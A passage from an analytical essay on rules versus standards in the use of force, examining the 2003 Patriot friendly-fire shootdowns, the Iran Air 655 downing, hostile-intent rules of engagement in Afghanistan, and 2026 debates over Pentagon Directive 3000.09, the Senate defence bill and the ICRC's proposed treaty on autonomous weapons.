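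| Communications | The battery's equipment was still in transit, so it reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio |
| The battery's IFF | It lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not show |
| Airspace planning | The route home ignored the positions of Patriot batteries |
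| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

Only the first two are faults in rules about when to shoot. The others explain why nothing caught the error. The board called the battery's isolation from the wider air picture "autonomous operation", but people still made the decision to fire.

The Defense Science Board looked at all three incidents and emphasised other problems. It criticised the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in many training exercises without anyone fixing it, and the poor sharing of data between Patriot and other air-defence systems. It also thought that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. That criticism applies to both the F/A-18 and the Tornado, whereas the British finding about criteria explains only the Tornado.

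### A readable rule that nobody had tested enough

The share of Patriot engagements that were wrongful depended as much on how many missiles and friendly aircraft were in the air as on the classification rule. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of fighting that the Defense Science Board examined, and the Patriots made two wrongful engagements, or one for every 20,500 sorties. Because the batteries had only nine real missiles to engage, those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of their 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2 per cent.

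Testing for such rare errors takes many flights. By the 3/N formula, showing that a battery wrongly engages fewer than one sortie in 20,500 would take about 61,500 varied friendly sorties without a mistake, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per observation may have been below one in a million.

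Hawley found that a series of operational tests before the 2003 war had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Developers never fully fixed the fault, and warnings about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Testers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody checked whether they could. Anecdotal reports also described near misses with friendly aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War.

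A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode had been adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There is little friendly traffic at that height, and a country under nuclear attack will tolerate many mistakes. Patriot used the same kind of logic at lower altitudes, where there were thousands of allied aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use automatic mode, but the system's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 weakened that caution.

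Engineers could read the criteria, but that did not protect the Tornado's crew. Someone still had to compare the criteria with the flight paths of returning friendly aircraft, including those whose transponders had failed.

### Repairing the rule

After the accident, the written criteria helped the British board identify the condition that had gone wrong, explain why it was so broad and say what should replace it. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, traced the failure up the chain of command. The battery's crew could have typed narrower criteria into the system through its tabular displays, but battalion headquarters never told them to, though it could have done so by radio even without a data link. Above the battalion, the combined headquarters had no policy requiring criteria to match the weapons expected in Iraq.

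Narrowing the missile profile can reduce the number of friendly aircraft that the computer mistakes for missiles. Suppose, with invented figures, that one friendly flight in 100 fits the profile and one transponder in 200 fails. If the two are unrelated, the computer will classify one friendly flight in 20,000 as a missile. Tightening the profile until it fits only one friendly flight in 1,000 cuts that to one in 200,000, without any improvement in the transponders.

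The tighter profile may also miss a missile that Iraq was not known to have, and an anti-radiation missile that a battery fails to recognise can kill its crew. McCarthy therefore wanted criteria that were neither too broad nor too narrow. Setting them requires a judgment about acceptable risk, but officers can make it before the battle and record the figure they chose.

A written rule is much easier to audit after an accident than a learned classifier. If the Patriot had used a classifier, replaying the Tornado's descent might have shown investigators which inputs mattered, but they would have had no written criteria for anti-radiation missiles to tighten. Retraining the model on that descent might have fixed this case and changed its answers to others, so they would have had to retest the whole model.

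Another possible fix is to delay firing. Larry Lewis, who wrote the naval-analysis study, argues in the Brookings article that a military can accept more risk to a machine than to people, and so can have the machine hold fire until more information is available. An uncrewed battery defending only itself could have let the Tornado come closer, but a battery protecting troops from ballistic missiles has much less freedom to wait.

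### What changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded to the second loss by taking away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries launched no more missiles in that war. Hawley writes that it was lucky they faced no more ballistic missiles, since there is often too little time to get permission to fire. The Air Force still held that authority when he wrote in 2017.

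The British changes mostly concerned IFF. The RAF's commander recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of each aircraft's replies after take-off. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF planned to refit its whole Tornado GR4 fleet with a newer system by mid-2007. The classification criteria were in American software, and the British board recommended that the American investigators receive its full report.

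The US Army revised Patriot's software, command arrangements and training. It taught crews to question the computer's classifications and rehearsed incidents like those of 2003. Yet friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of the new software, according to Hawley, who blamed poor training in particular. A decade later he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

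Brookings reports that by 2020 the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews could choose either mode and typically used the automatic one. The manual-mode rule protects an aircraft only if the computer classes it as an aircraft. In 2003 the computer had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the F/A-18's loss resulted from a target it had classed as a ballistic missile, so the rule would not have covered either engagement.

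### Later shootdowns

The closest repeat took place at sea on 22 December 2024, when the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The cruiser had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the ships, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the cruiser's IFF system was malfunctioning and that operators who had just come on shift did not know. The data link that should have compensated for this kept dropping out, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

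The Navy incident resembles the Tornado shootdown in that an aircraft was mistaken for a missile, the people relying on IFF did not know it was faulty, and the picture of the surrounding traffic was poor. But *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's inquiry, published in December 2025, blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment. Those causes belong with the lower rows of the table, and narrower missile criteria would not have removed them.

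The losses of 2026 are weaker evidence. *Iran conflict 2026* (Jennings, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March, during the war with Iran, and that all six crew members ejected. This shows that aircraft remain at risk from allied air defences, but does not establish that a classification rule failed. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that another American aircraft brought down an F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December through what the US military called "incorrect targeting". No ground battery fired, so the criteria in a system like Patriot could not have been the cause.

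## A standard applied by people: hostile intent in rules of engagement

The Patriot crews of 2003 could fire in self-defence once a computer had classed a track as a missile, but most American commanders have to judge for themselves what the other side is about to do. Their authority to fire first comes from the self-defence provisions of the Standing Rules of Engagement, and these provisions are standards. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues the rules, which cover nearly all US operations abroad, in peace and in war.

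### What the definitions leave open

Just Security's *Iranian Gunboat Harassment and the Rules of Engagement* (2020) quotes the main definitions from the 2005 edition. The table restates them in simpler words.

| Term | Meaning | What a commander still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | An attack or other use of force against US forces or designated people or property, or force used directly to impede their mission | Whether blocking or ramming counts as force |
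| Hostile intent | The threat of imminent force of the same kinds | What somebody else is about to do |
| Imminence | A judgment on all the facts known at the time; it need not mean "immediate" | How far ahead to look |
| Necessity | Force only while the hostile act or intent continues, with a warning first if time permits | Whether anything short of force would work |
| Proportionality | Enough force to respond decisively, and no more than the situation requires | How much is enough |

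A hostile act comes closest to a rule, because a captain can usually tell when he is under fire. Judging hostile intent requires a prediction, and none of these definitions specifies a distance, a speed or a number of warnings. A unit commander also has an "inherent right and obligation" to defend his unit, so holding fire can be a breach of duty as well as a mistake.

The Navy learned about that mistake in 1987, when an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had identified the jet when it was about 70 miles away and had sent warnings. A congressional committee concluded that the duty to try de-escalation first had probably made the captain hesitate. Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules that emphasized they did not have to be shot at before responding.

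Fixed rules also invite the evasion that Sunstein described. Taliban fighters in Afghanistan learned that some foreign troops were not allowed to shoot an unarmed man, so they fired and then dropped their rifles. Drafters also could not easily list the threats in advance, since a man with a phone might be directing mortar fire or making an ordinary call. *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (Corn, 2016) describes the balance drafters have to strike between limits so tight that troops hesitate to protect themselves and limits so loose that they lead to killings that undermine the mission.

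### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. According to *The Fog of War*, a Navy history (Cox, 2018), the cruiser had followed them into Iranian waters against standing orders. During the fight Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later two missiles from the Vincennes hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

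The main evidence is the Navy's inquiry, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. Early in the flight an operator reported a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Captain Will Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. At 20 miles he waited because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar, and he fired at about 10 miles.

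| What Rogers took as a sign of attack | What the tapes and the inquiry established |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was descending | It climbed throughout and was near 13,000 feet at launch |
| It was sending a military code | It sent only a code that civilian and military aircraft both use |
| It was off the centre line of its airway | It was 3.4 miles off, in an airway 20 miles wide |
| It was gaining speed | True, as for any airliner climbing after take-off |
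| It was flying straight at the ship | True, but the ship had moved to within a mile of the airway's centre line |
| It ignored repeated warnings | True, but the pilot was probably not monitoring the emergency frequency |
| It gave off no radar signals | The ship detected none, but Rogers knew that F-14s could fly with their radar off |

The data contradicted the first two signs. The others fitted an airliner about as well as a fighter, and some could hardly have counted in the airliner's favour. For example, radar signals from an F-14 would have confirmed the threat, but their absence did not rule it out. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reasoned in his review that an attacker might use a civilian code or stay in an airway as camouflage. By that reasoning, an airliner could do little to show it was harmless except answer the radio or turn away.

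Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and held fire. He pointed his missile radar at it and got no reaction. Cox writes that Carlson saw it climbing with no sign of a fighter's radar and decided it was an airliner. Carlson assumed that the more advanced cruiser had better information, so he did not pass on his view. The two captains' situations differed, because the aircraft was heading for Rogers's ship and would pass Carlson's at a distance.

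Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter. Made-up figures can illustrate their disagreement. If the chance of an attack is 5 per cent before any signs, and five independent weak signs are each 1.25 times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner, together they roughly triple the odds and raise the chance to 14 per cent. If 60 per cent of attackers but only 1 per cent of departing airliners would be descending at that range, a report of a descent then raises the chance to 91 per cent, while a report of a climb lowers it to 6 per cent.

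If Rogers started from a 50 per cent chance that the aircraft was attacking, because he was already fighting Iranian boats, the chance would be 55 per cent even if he knew it was climbing. Crowe's view depends on a starting figure of about that size. The inquiry lists eight F-14 patrols from Bandar Abbas in the eight days before the shootdown and ten civilian flights scheduled from there on the day itself, which favours a lower figure. The standing rules direct a commander to consider all the facts, but do not specify how suspicious he should be at the outset or how sure he must be before he fires.

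### What the inquiry could not settle

Without the tapes, which were excellent, the crew's account might have been accepted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying faster than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal corridor. Several crew members sincerely remembered it as low and descending. One recalled 7,800 feet, which was its altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

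But the tapes did not show why the crew made the false reports. The military code may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Medical officers suggested that the man who reported a descent had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty thought the man might also have confused range with altitude.

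Another theory is that the crew confused two track numbers. The ship first labelled the airliner 4474 and then 4131. Cox writes that Rogers asked about 4474 after the computer had reassigned that number to an American jet descending far away. A Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The Vicennes incident*, also considered a number swap as a possible cause. The inquiry found no crossover on the data link between ships, but a person could still have used the old number. The inquiry's timeline shows an operator briefly calling up 4474 when that track was 110 miles away and moving at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it had been flying at about 385.

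The ship had not recorded what Rogers and his two senior advisers did at their consoles. Iran did not supply the flight recorders, so nobody could establish whether the pilot heard the warnings. The inquiry found that Rogers had acted prudently and within the rules of engagement, but the published version of its report omits nearly all the rules, so outsiders cannot check that finding.

A Patriot computer gave its crew wrong information in 2003, whereas the Vincennes's computer had the right altitude but the officer advising Rogers did not look at it. The Navy judged Rogers on what he had been told. It could hardly have judged him otherwise under a standard based on the facts known at the time, but this means a captain can comply with the standard and still kill 290 people by mistake.

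### One definition, four armies

Gaston (2017), in *When Looks Could Kill*, studied a much larger disagreement than Rogers and Carlson's, among American, French, German and British forces in Afghanistan. The NATO mission there had common definitions of hostile act and hostile intent. Gaston drew on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers, some from a Harvard project in 2012 and the rest from 2014 to 2016. Interviewers typically described the same five situations and asked interviewees whether they could fire.

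| Situation | US | France | Germany, after mid-2009 | UK, before mid-2007 | UK, later, self-defence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man seems about to shoot | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | No |
| He has fired and dropped his weapon | Yes | No | About half said yes | Perhaps not | No |
| He is carrying a mortar | Once he sets it up or aims it | No | Doubtful | If clearly a threat | No |
| He seems to be burying a bomb | Yes, with some evidence | Only on a specific order | In theory, but rarely sure enough | Yes, if sure | No |
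| He seems to be reporting troop movements by phone | Yes, if an attack seems near | Only on a specific order | No | Yes | No |

Part of this disagreement was about authority rather than definitions. American forces treat hostile intent as part of self-defence, so they always have the power to respond to it. The Europeans based self-defence on domestic criminal law and treated hostile intent as grounds for an attack, which commanders could forbid. Britain forbade such attacks in July 2007, when it put its troops on peacekeeping rules, although its law of self-defence had not changed.

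The remaining difference was over imminence. A German commander described a known bomb-maker working in a remote place, whose bomb could not reach any troops for several days. He said Americans would consider the bomb-maker a lawful target and Germans would not.

Gaston links the broad American reading to civilian deaths. The US Army's lessons-learned centre found that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan occurred in self-defence situations, and a Defense Department study found that mistaken perceptions of hostile intent were among the leading causes. In one case, a platoon commander mistook the sickles of four women cutting grass on a hilltop for weapons, and his troops killed the women with an anti-tank missile. An investigator called the American use of hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012.

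This is good evidence that the standard produces fatal mistakes, but weaker evidence that the American reading produces more of them per encounter than a European reading would have, because nobody counted the encounters. American troops generally fought in more violent areas and served 12 to 18 months at a time, compared with four to six for many Europeans. Narrow readings did not prevent every mistake. In 2013 British troops called in a helicopter strike on a man who was carrying watermelons home from the bazaar because they thought he was laying a bomb.

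Soldiers under narrow readings had the opposite complaint. One British soldier said they meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Another recalled headquarters refusing permission to fire on three men who walked past with a rifle, a radio and a mortar while his unit had people exposed on the ground. German troops were also refused permission when they watched armed Taliban getting into firing positions. Narrow readings could also harm missions. An investigator told Gaston that armed gangs in the Central African Republic knew how little French peacekeepers were allowed to do and threw pieces of their victims' flesh at the peacekeepers.

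These accounts are also anecdotes, and there are no figures for how many soldiers died because they had to wait. A British commander disputed the complaint, saying the restrictions "didn't stop people from protecting themselves". Both sides may be right about different places, since the British kept peacekeeping rules in Helmand through some of its worst fighting.

### Wider without a new word

On 15 April 2020, eleven Iranian gunboats repeatedly crossed the bows and sterns of six American ships in the Persian Gulf, coming within 10 yards of one of the ships. The American commander decided that this was harassment and held fire. President Trump then instructed the Navy to "shoot down and destroy" Iranian gunboats that "harass" US ships.

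He did not change the standing rules. Just Security argued that harassment would not usually count as hostile intent unless the boats seemed about to use their weapons, and that firing on them for harassment alone would be unlawful. If so, the order was either a reminder of existing authority or an unlawful threat.

Knowing that the president wanted such boats destroyed could still have changed what captains did, because a captain must weigh every fact he knows. If a boat made another pass at 10 yards, he might find hostile intent where his predecessor had found none, and cite the same definition. If the limit had been a rule against firing on boats more than 10 yards away, somebody would have had to change the number to loosen it, and the change would have left a record.

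Strict rules on attack can also widen the standard, because subordinates may invoke self-defence to get around them. In September 2009 a German colonel at Kunduz wanted an airstrike on two hijacked fuel tankers that were stuck in mud. New directives had restricted airstrikes but could not restrict self-defence. He declared that his troops faced an immediate threat, and the strike killed an estimated 100 to 150 people, mostly civilians. A senior officer told Gaston that the declaration was the only way the colonel could have got the aircraft.

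### When nobody is on board

If the drone boat from the first section meets those gunboats, its owner must first decide whether the boat has any claim to self-defence. The American rules give individual self-defence only to "military members", which excludes the boat. But a commander may defend US forces and designated property, so he could probably treat an attack on the boat as a hostile act. The French and British versions that Gaston describes depend on a threat to life. They fit a boat with no one aboard badly, so its owner would probably need a separate authority to use force, which commanders could withhold.

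Corn argued that service members use force as agents of the state and have no personal right of self-preservation that overrides orders. His subject was soldiers, but if he is right, a machine's lack of a life to protect does not prevent a state from authorising it to use force. The state also has no reason to automatically give the machine as much latitude as a soldier.

How much force the boat should have is a separate matter. Let p be the chance that an approaching aircraft is attacking, L the lives lost if the ship wrongly holds fire, and H the lives lost if it wrongly shoots. Counting all lives equally, firing saves lives on average only when

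p > H / (H + L)

If L is the Stark's 37 dead and H is Flight 655's 290, a captain should be at least 89 per cent sure before firing. For an empty boat L is zero, so under this formula no degree of certainty justifies firing. The formula leaves out the price of the boat, any secrets on board and the value of deterring the next attack. Those might justify warning shots or disabling an engine, but they are poor reasons to risk shooting down an airliner.

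The American proportionality test measures force against what would stop the attack, not against what the attack threatens, so it might allow the boat to kill a gunboat's crew to save itself. The necessity test is more restrictive, because the boat can retreat or accept a hit when a crewed ship could not reasonably do so. Governments may also give less weight to losing an uncrewed craft. In June 2019 Trump called off strikes on Iran for shooting down an American surveillance drone, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate. That decision concerned retaliation, but the same reasoning applies to a boat defending itself.

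This changes if the boat is guarding people. American unit self-defence can extend to partner forces anywhere in the large area an aircraft covers. In 2016 the United States cited unit self-defence to justify a strike on a training camp in Somalia that killed about 150 alleged fighters, saying they were planning an imminent attack. A boat with no right to protect itself could have very wide authority if its orders included defending every friendly ship in the strait.

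An autonomous system would also need a substitute for the captain's sense of threat. Software using the Vincennes's own sensors could have detected that the airliner was climbing, but not that it was an airliner, because the radar could not distinguish aircraft by size or type. If engineers had copied Rogers's list of signs, the software would have counted radar silence as consistent with an attack, as he did. Anyone writing rules of engagement for machines to check would have to decide which observations count as evidence against hostile intent.

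The labels used to train a model to judge hostile intent would depend on who supplied them and when. Rogers and Carlson would have labelled Flight 655 differently. A model trained on a British soldier's answers would learn to fire on a man with a phone if the answers came from 2006 but not if they came from 2008, because the soldier's orders had changed. Asking a distant officer to approve each shot helps only if he can see more than the machine's conclusion. Rogers's superior approved the engagement on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first, but he had no time to verify that the aircraft was an F-14.

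The simplest alternative is to drop hostile intent as a ground for firing in the boat's own defense and let it fire only after a hostile act. The owner would lose some boats, and an adversary who learned of the limit could throw a line aboard and tow one away. The owner would then have to decide whether towing counts as "force".

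## Human judgment as the legal test: the Pentagon directive and the Geneva talks

Definitions of hostile intent govern when a commander may fire. Other texts concern how much of that decision a person must keep when a weapon can choose its own targets. The main American one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for about a decade over whether the world needs a treaty on the subject.

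These texts govern human control over force, and they limit escalation only indirectly. Someone who has to approve or supervise an attack may stop it on realising that it could start a war, but may also order it. People decided to fire on Iran Air 655, for example. The directive also does not apply to unarmed craft, cyber capabilities or mines, any of which could provoke an adversary. An unarmed version of the drone boat from the first section could run straight at a foreign warship without breaching the directive.

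### The central phrase

Under the Pentagon directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive's glossary defines "operator", "fielding" and "operating state", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

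That makes it a standard, because somebody has to decide how much judgment is appropriate for each weapon and perhaps for each use. If software proposes 100 targets an hour and one officer accepts or rejects each, she has 36 seconds per target. That may be plenty for a missile over open sea and far too little for a house in a city. The phrase allows for this difference, while a fixed minimum of 36 seconds would apply equally to both.

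The phrase also does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive permits autonomous weapons and sets out how to get them approved, so a commander may exercise her judgment when she decides where and when to switch one on. A separate clause requires the people who use these weapons to do so with "appropriate care", which is another standard.

### The parts that work like rules

The Pentagon directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Whether all three approved is a question of fact, but most of what they must verify first requires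 judgment, including whether the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment. The approval rule therefore ensures only that senior officials apply the standard.

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed craft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
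- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft, on the same condition;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Officials can often sort a weapon into these categories from its design and intended use. A system like Patriot, protecting a base under an operator's supervision, seems to fit the second category, and an armed drone boat shooting down incoming missiles fits the third. Such defensive weapons can still cause an international incident, as the Patriot losses of 2003 suggest.

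Whether the review rule applies also depends on standards. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those already approved. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

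The limits on time and area are harder to classify as a rule or a standard. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The directive gives no hours or kilometres, so the commander has to supply them. If she sets figures, such as six hours within a marked area, the clause works like a rule, because software can check the time and the weapon's position, and an investigator can later check the log. If she doesn't, the clause remains a standard. Even with figures, the clause does not prevent her from choosing an area that contains a foreign fleet.

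The directive also calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", who are insiders. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official replied that he could not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).

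This secrecy does more harm to a standard than to a rule. Drivers and their lawyers learn what "reasonable" means partly from published judgments. The reviewers' decisions could gradually settle the meaning of "appropriate" in the same way, but only for people allowed to read them.

### An order to rewrite the directive

In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026), Human Rights Watch objected that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with the AI developer Anthropic, which had asked for something much closer to a rule, excluding weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement.

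The directive was still in place in June, when President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to finish the update and required annual reviews after that. The update had to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, but the memorandum does not repeat the directive's phrase about human judgment. It calls for "controllable" systems, meaning that people can monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A commander could arguably meet that test by correcting a weapon only after its first bad strike.

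A week later Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause them (Gallego 2026). An ally might then restrict American forces' use of its bases or airspace. Of these risks, manipulation is the most relevant to escalation, since a third party could use it to set two friendly governments against each other.

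The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

Much of the argument about its replacement concerns definitions. The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on who selects the target, as Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, explains while calling for a more modest update. The test was simple when an operator picked out a tank and a missile homed in on it. It is much less informative when software draws up a list of targets and an officer approves every item, because she has formally made the selection. Two proposals would widen the directive's reach:

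- CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.
- The House Armed Services Committee would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

*Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, countered that definitions would not solve the problem and that engineers should build human control into the machines.

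The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June would forbid the military to use AI or autonomy to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve. But the bill would require weapons to have certain features, including a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. An inspector can check for most of these features, so they are closer to rules than the general requirement of human judgment is.

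The bill also flatly prohibits using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This clause limits escalation more directly than any other discussed here. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of moving towards debate on the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

### The Red Cross proposal

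The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all the others. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, starts from how these weapons find their targets. A sensor matches something in the environment to a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle, and the match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. To judge whether the attack is legal, the user must consider every strike the weapon might make while active, which is feasible only if strict limits keep the number of possible strikes small.

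| Proposed clause | Kind | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons designed or used to target people directly | Rule | A weapon aimed at vehicles also kills their crews |
| Ban weapons whose workings and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain | Standard | How much understanding is sufficient |
| Limit the types of target | Rule, once states agree on a list | Whether a profile really separates listed targets from others |
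| Limit duration, area and scale | Rule, once somebody supplies figures | Who sets the figures, and whether they vary by mission |
| Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Rule | How anyone knows, and for how long it stays true |
| Require effective supervision and timely intervention | Standard | What counts as "effective" and "timely" |
| Require self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary | Standard for when, rule for the device | When it is necessary |

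The ban on unpredictable weapons could cover a machine-learning model that makes judgments. The ICRC's example is a machine-learning system whose functioning can change after activation, and a treaty could turn that example into a rule by banning any learning in the field. A frozen model would comply with that rule, but it might still fail the broader test of predictability because its owner could not explain most of its answers. Two governments could reasonably disagree about whether it fails.

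The ban on targeting people is the clearest of these limits, and it has the quality Schelling looked for because it singles out a whole class of weapon. The ICRC points to anti-personnel landmines, which states first restricted and then banned completely, and to blinding lasers, which states banned before the weapons were widely used.

The ICRC lists conflict escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons, but the clauses it proposes mainly protect civilians and soldiers. Militaries already use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians. In a crisis, before a war has begun, a rival's warship on the open sea could fit an approved target profile with no civilians nearby. Other law would forbid attacking it in peacetime, but the proposed limits on targets and places would do little to stop a weapon activated too early.

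### What governments wanted in November 2026

States have tried to negotiate such limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Delegates had to decide whether to start negotiating new rules and whether those rules should be legally binding.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, more than 70 ready to begin negotiations, and about a dozen opposed, among them the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). These are a campaigner's figures, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so even a much larger majority could not have imposed a treaty on the opponents.

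In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed that the convention's expert group spend five more years on a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could adopt and update such a text more quickly as technology changed, and that a treaty would put the countries that ratified it under different legal rules from those that did not. It also said that no one had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy could reduce the risk to civilians.

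The American argument about speed concerns whether a text is binding, not whether it is vague. Either a treaty or a voluntary code can consist entirely of standards or contain exact figures. For example, a non-binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people would give other governments a much clearer way to judge conduct than a binding duty to keep "appropriate" control.

The US and Chinese presidents had also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks recorded that agreement. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026), China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under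 human control". The word "always" sounds like a rule, but an officer could be "involved" by approving each shot or by having switched the weapon on a week earlier.

### What a vague text buys

Suppose one government will accept no more than six hours of unsupervised operation, and another will accept no limit shorter than 48 hours. No figure satisfies both, but both could sign a text that allows "an appropriate period". The main reason to accept vague wording is that the alternative may be no text at all. In the Senate committee, the Republican majority similarly accepted a Democratic text built around the undefined phrase about human judgment.

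The directive's vague wording on human judgment has also lasted, remaining in place since 2012 while AI has changed enormously. The more exact test of who selects the target has become outdated much faster, and several of the 2026 proposals try to fix it. But the vague wording's survival is only moderate evidence in its favour, because a phrase that never forces anyone to cancel a weapon would last just as long.

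Vague wording causes trouble when the second government leaves a weapon running for 40 hours. The first government considers this a breach, while the second believes it has complied. They now have to settle the argument they avoided during negotiations, possibly with their forces in contact. Inside one military, a superior can end such a dispute with an order, but no one has that authority over two rival governments. The case for vague wording is therefore much stronger for an internal directive than for an agreement between adversaries.

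### Proving a breach

The table shows what evidence would prove that a state had broken each of the main clauses. The American directive is internal policy, so breaking it would not in itself breach international law.

| Text | Evidence needed | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive: appropriate human judgment | Records of the decision, plus an agreed meaning of "appropriate" | Nobody, except perhaps where people had no influence at all |
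| Directive: two senior reviews | A fielded weapon with no approval, exemption or waiver | Pentagon officials, and Congress if they tell it |
| Directive: time and area | The commander's figures and a log of an engagement outside them | Investigators with the mission file |
| Senate draft: target-selection records | A weapon that keeps none | An inspector with access to the weapon |
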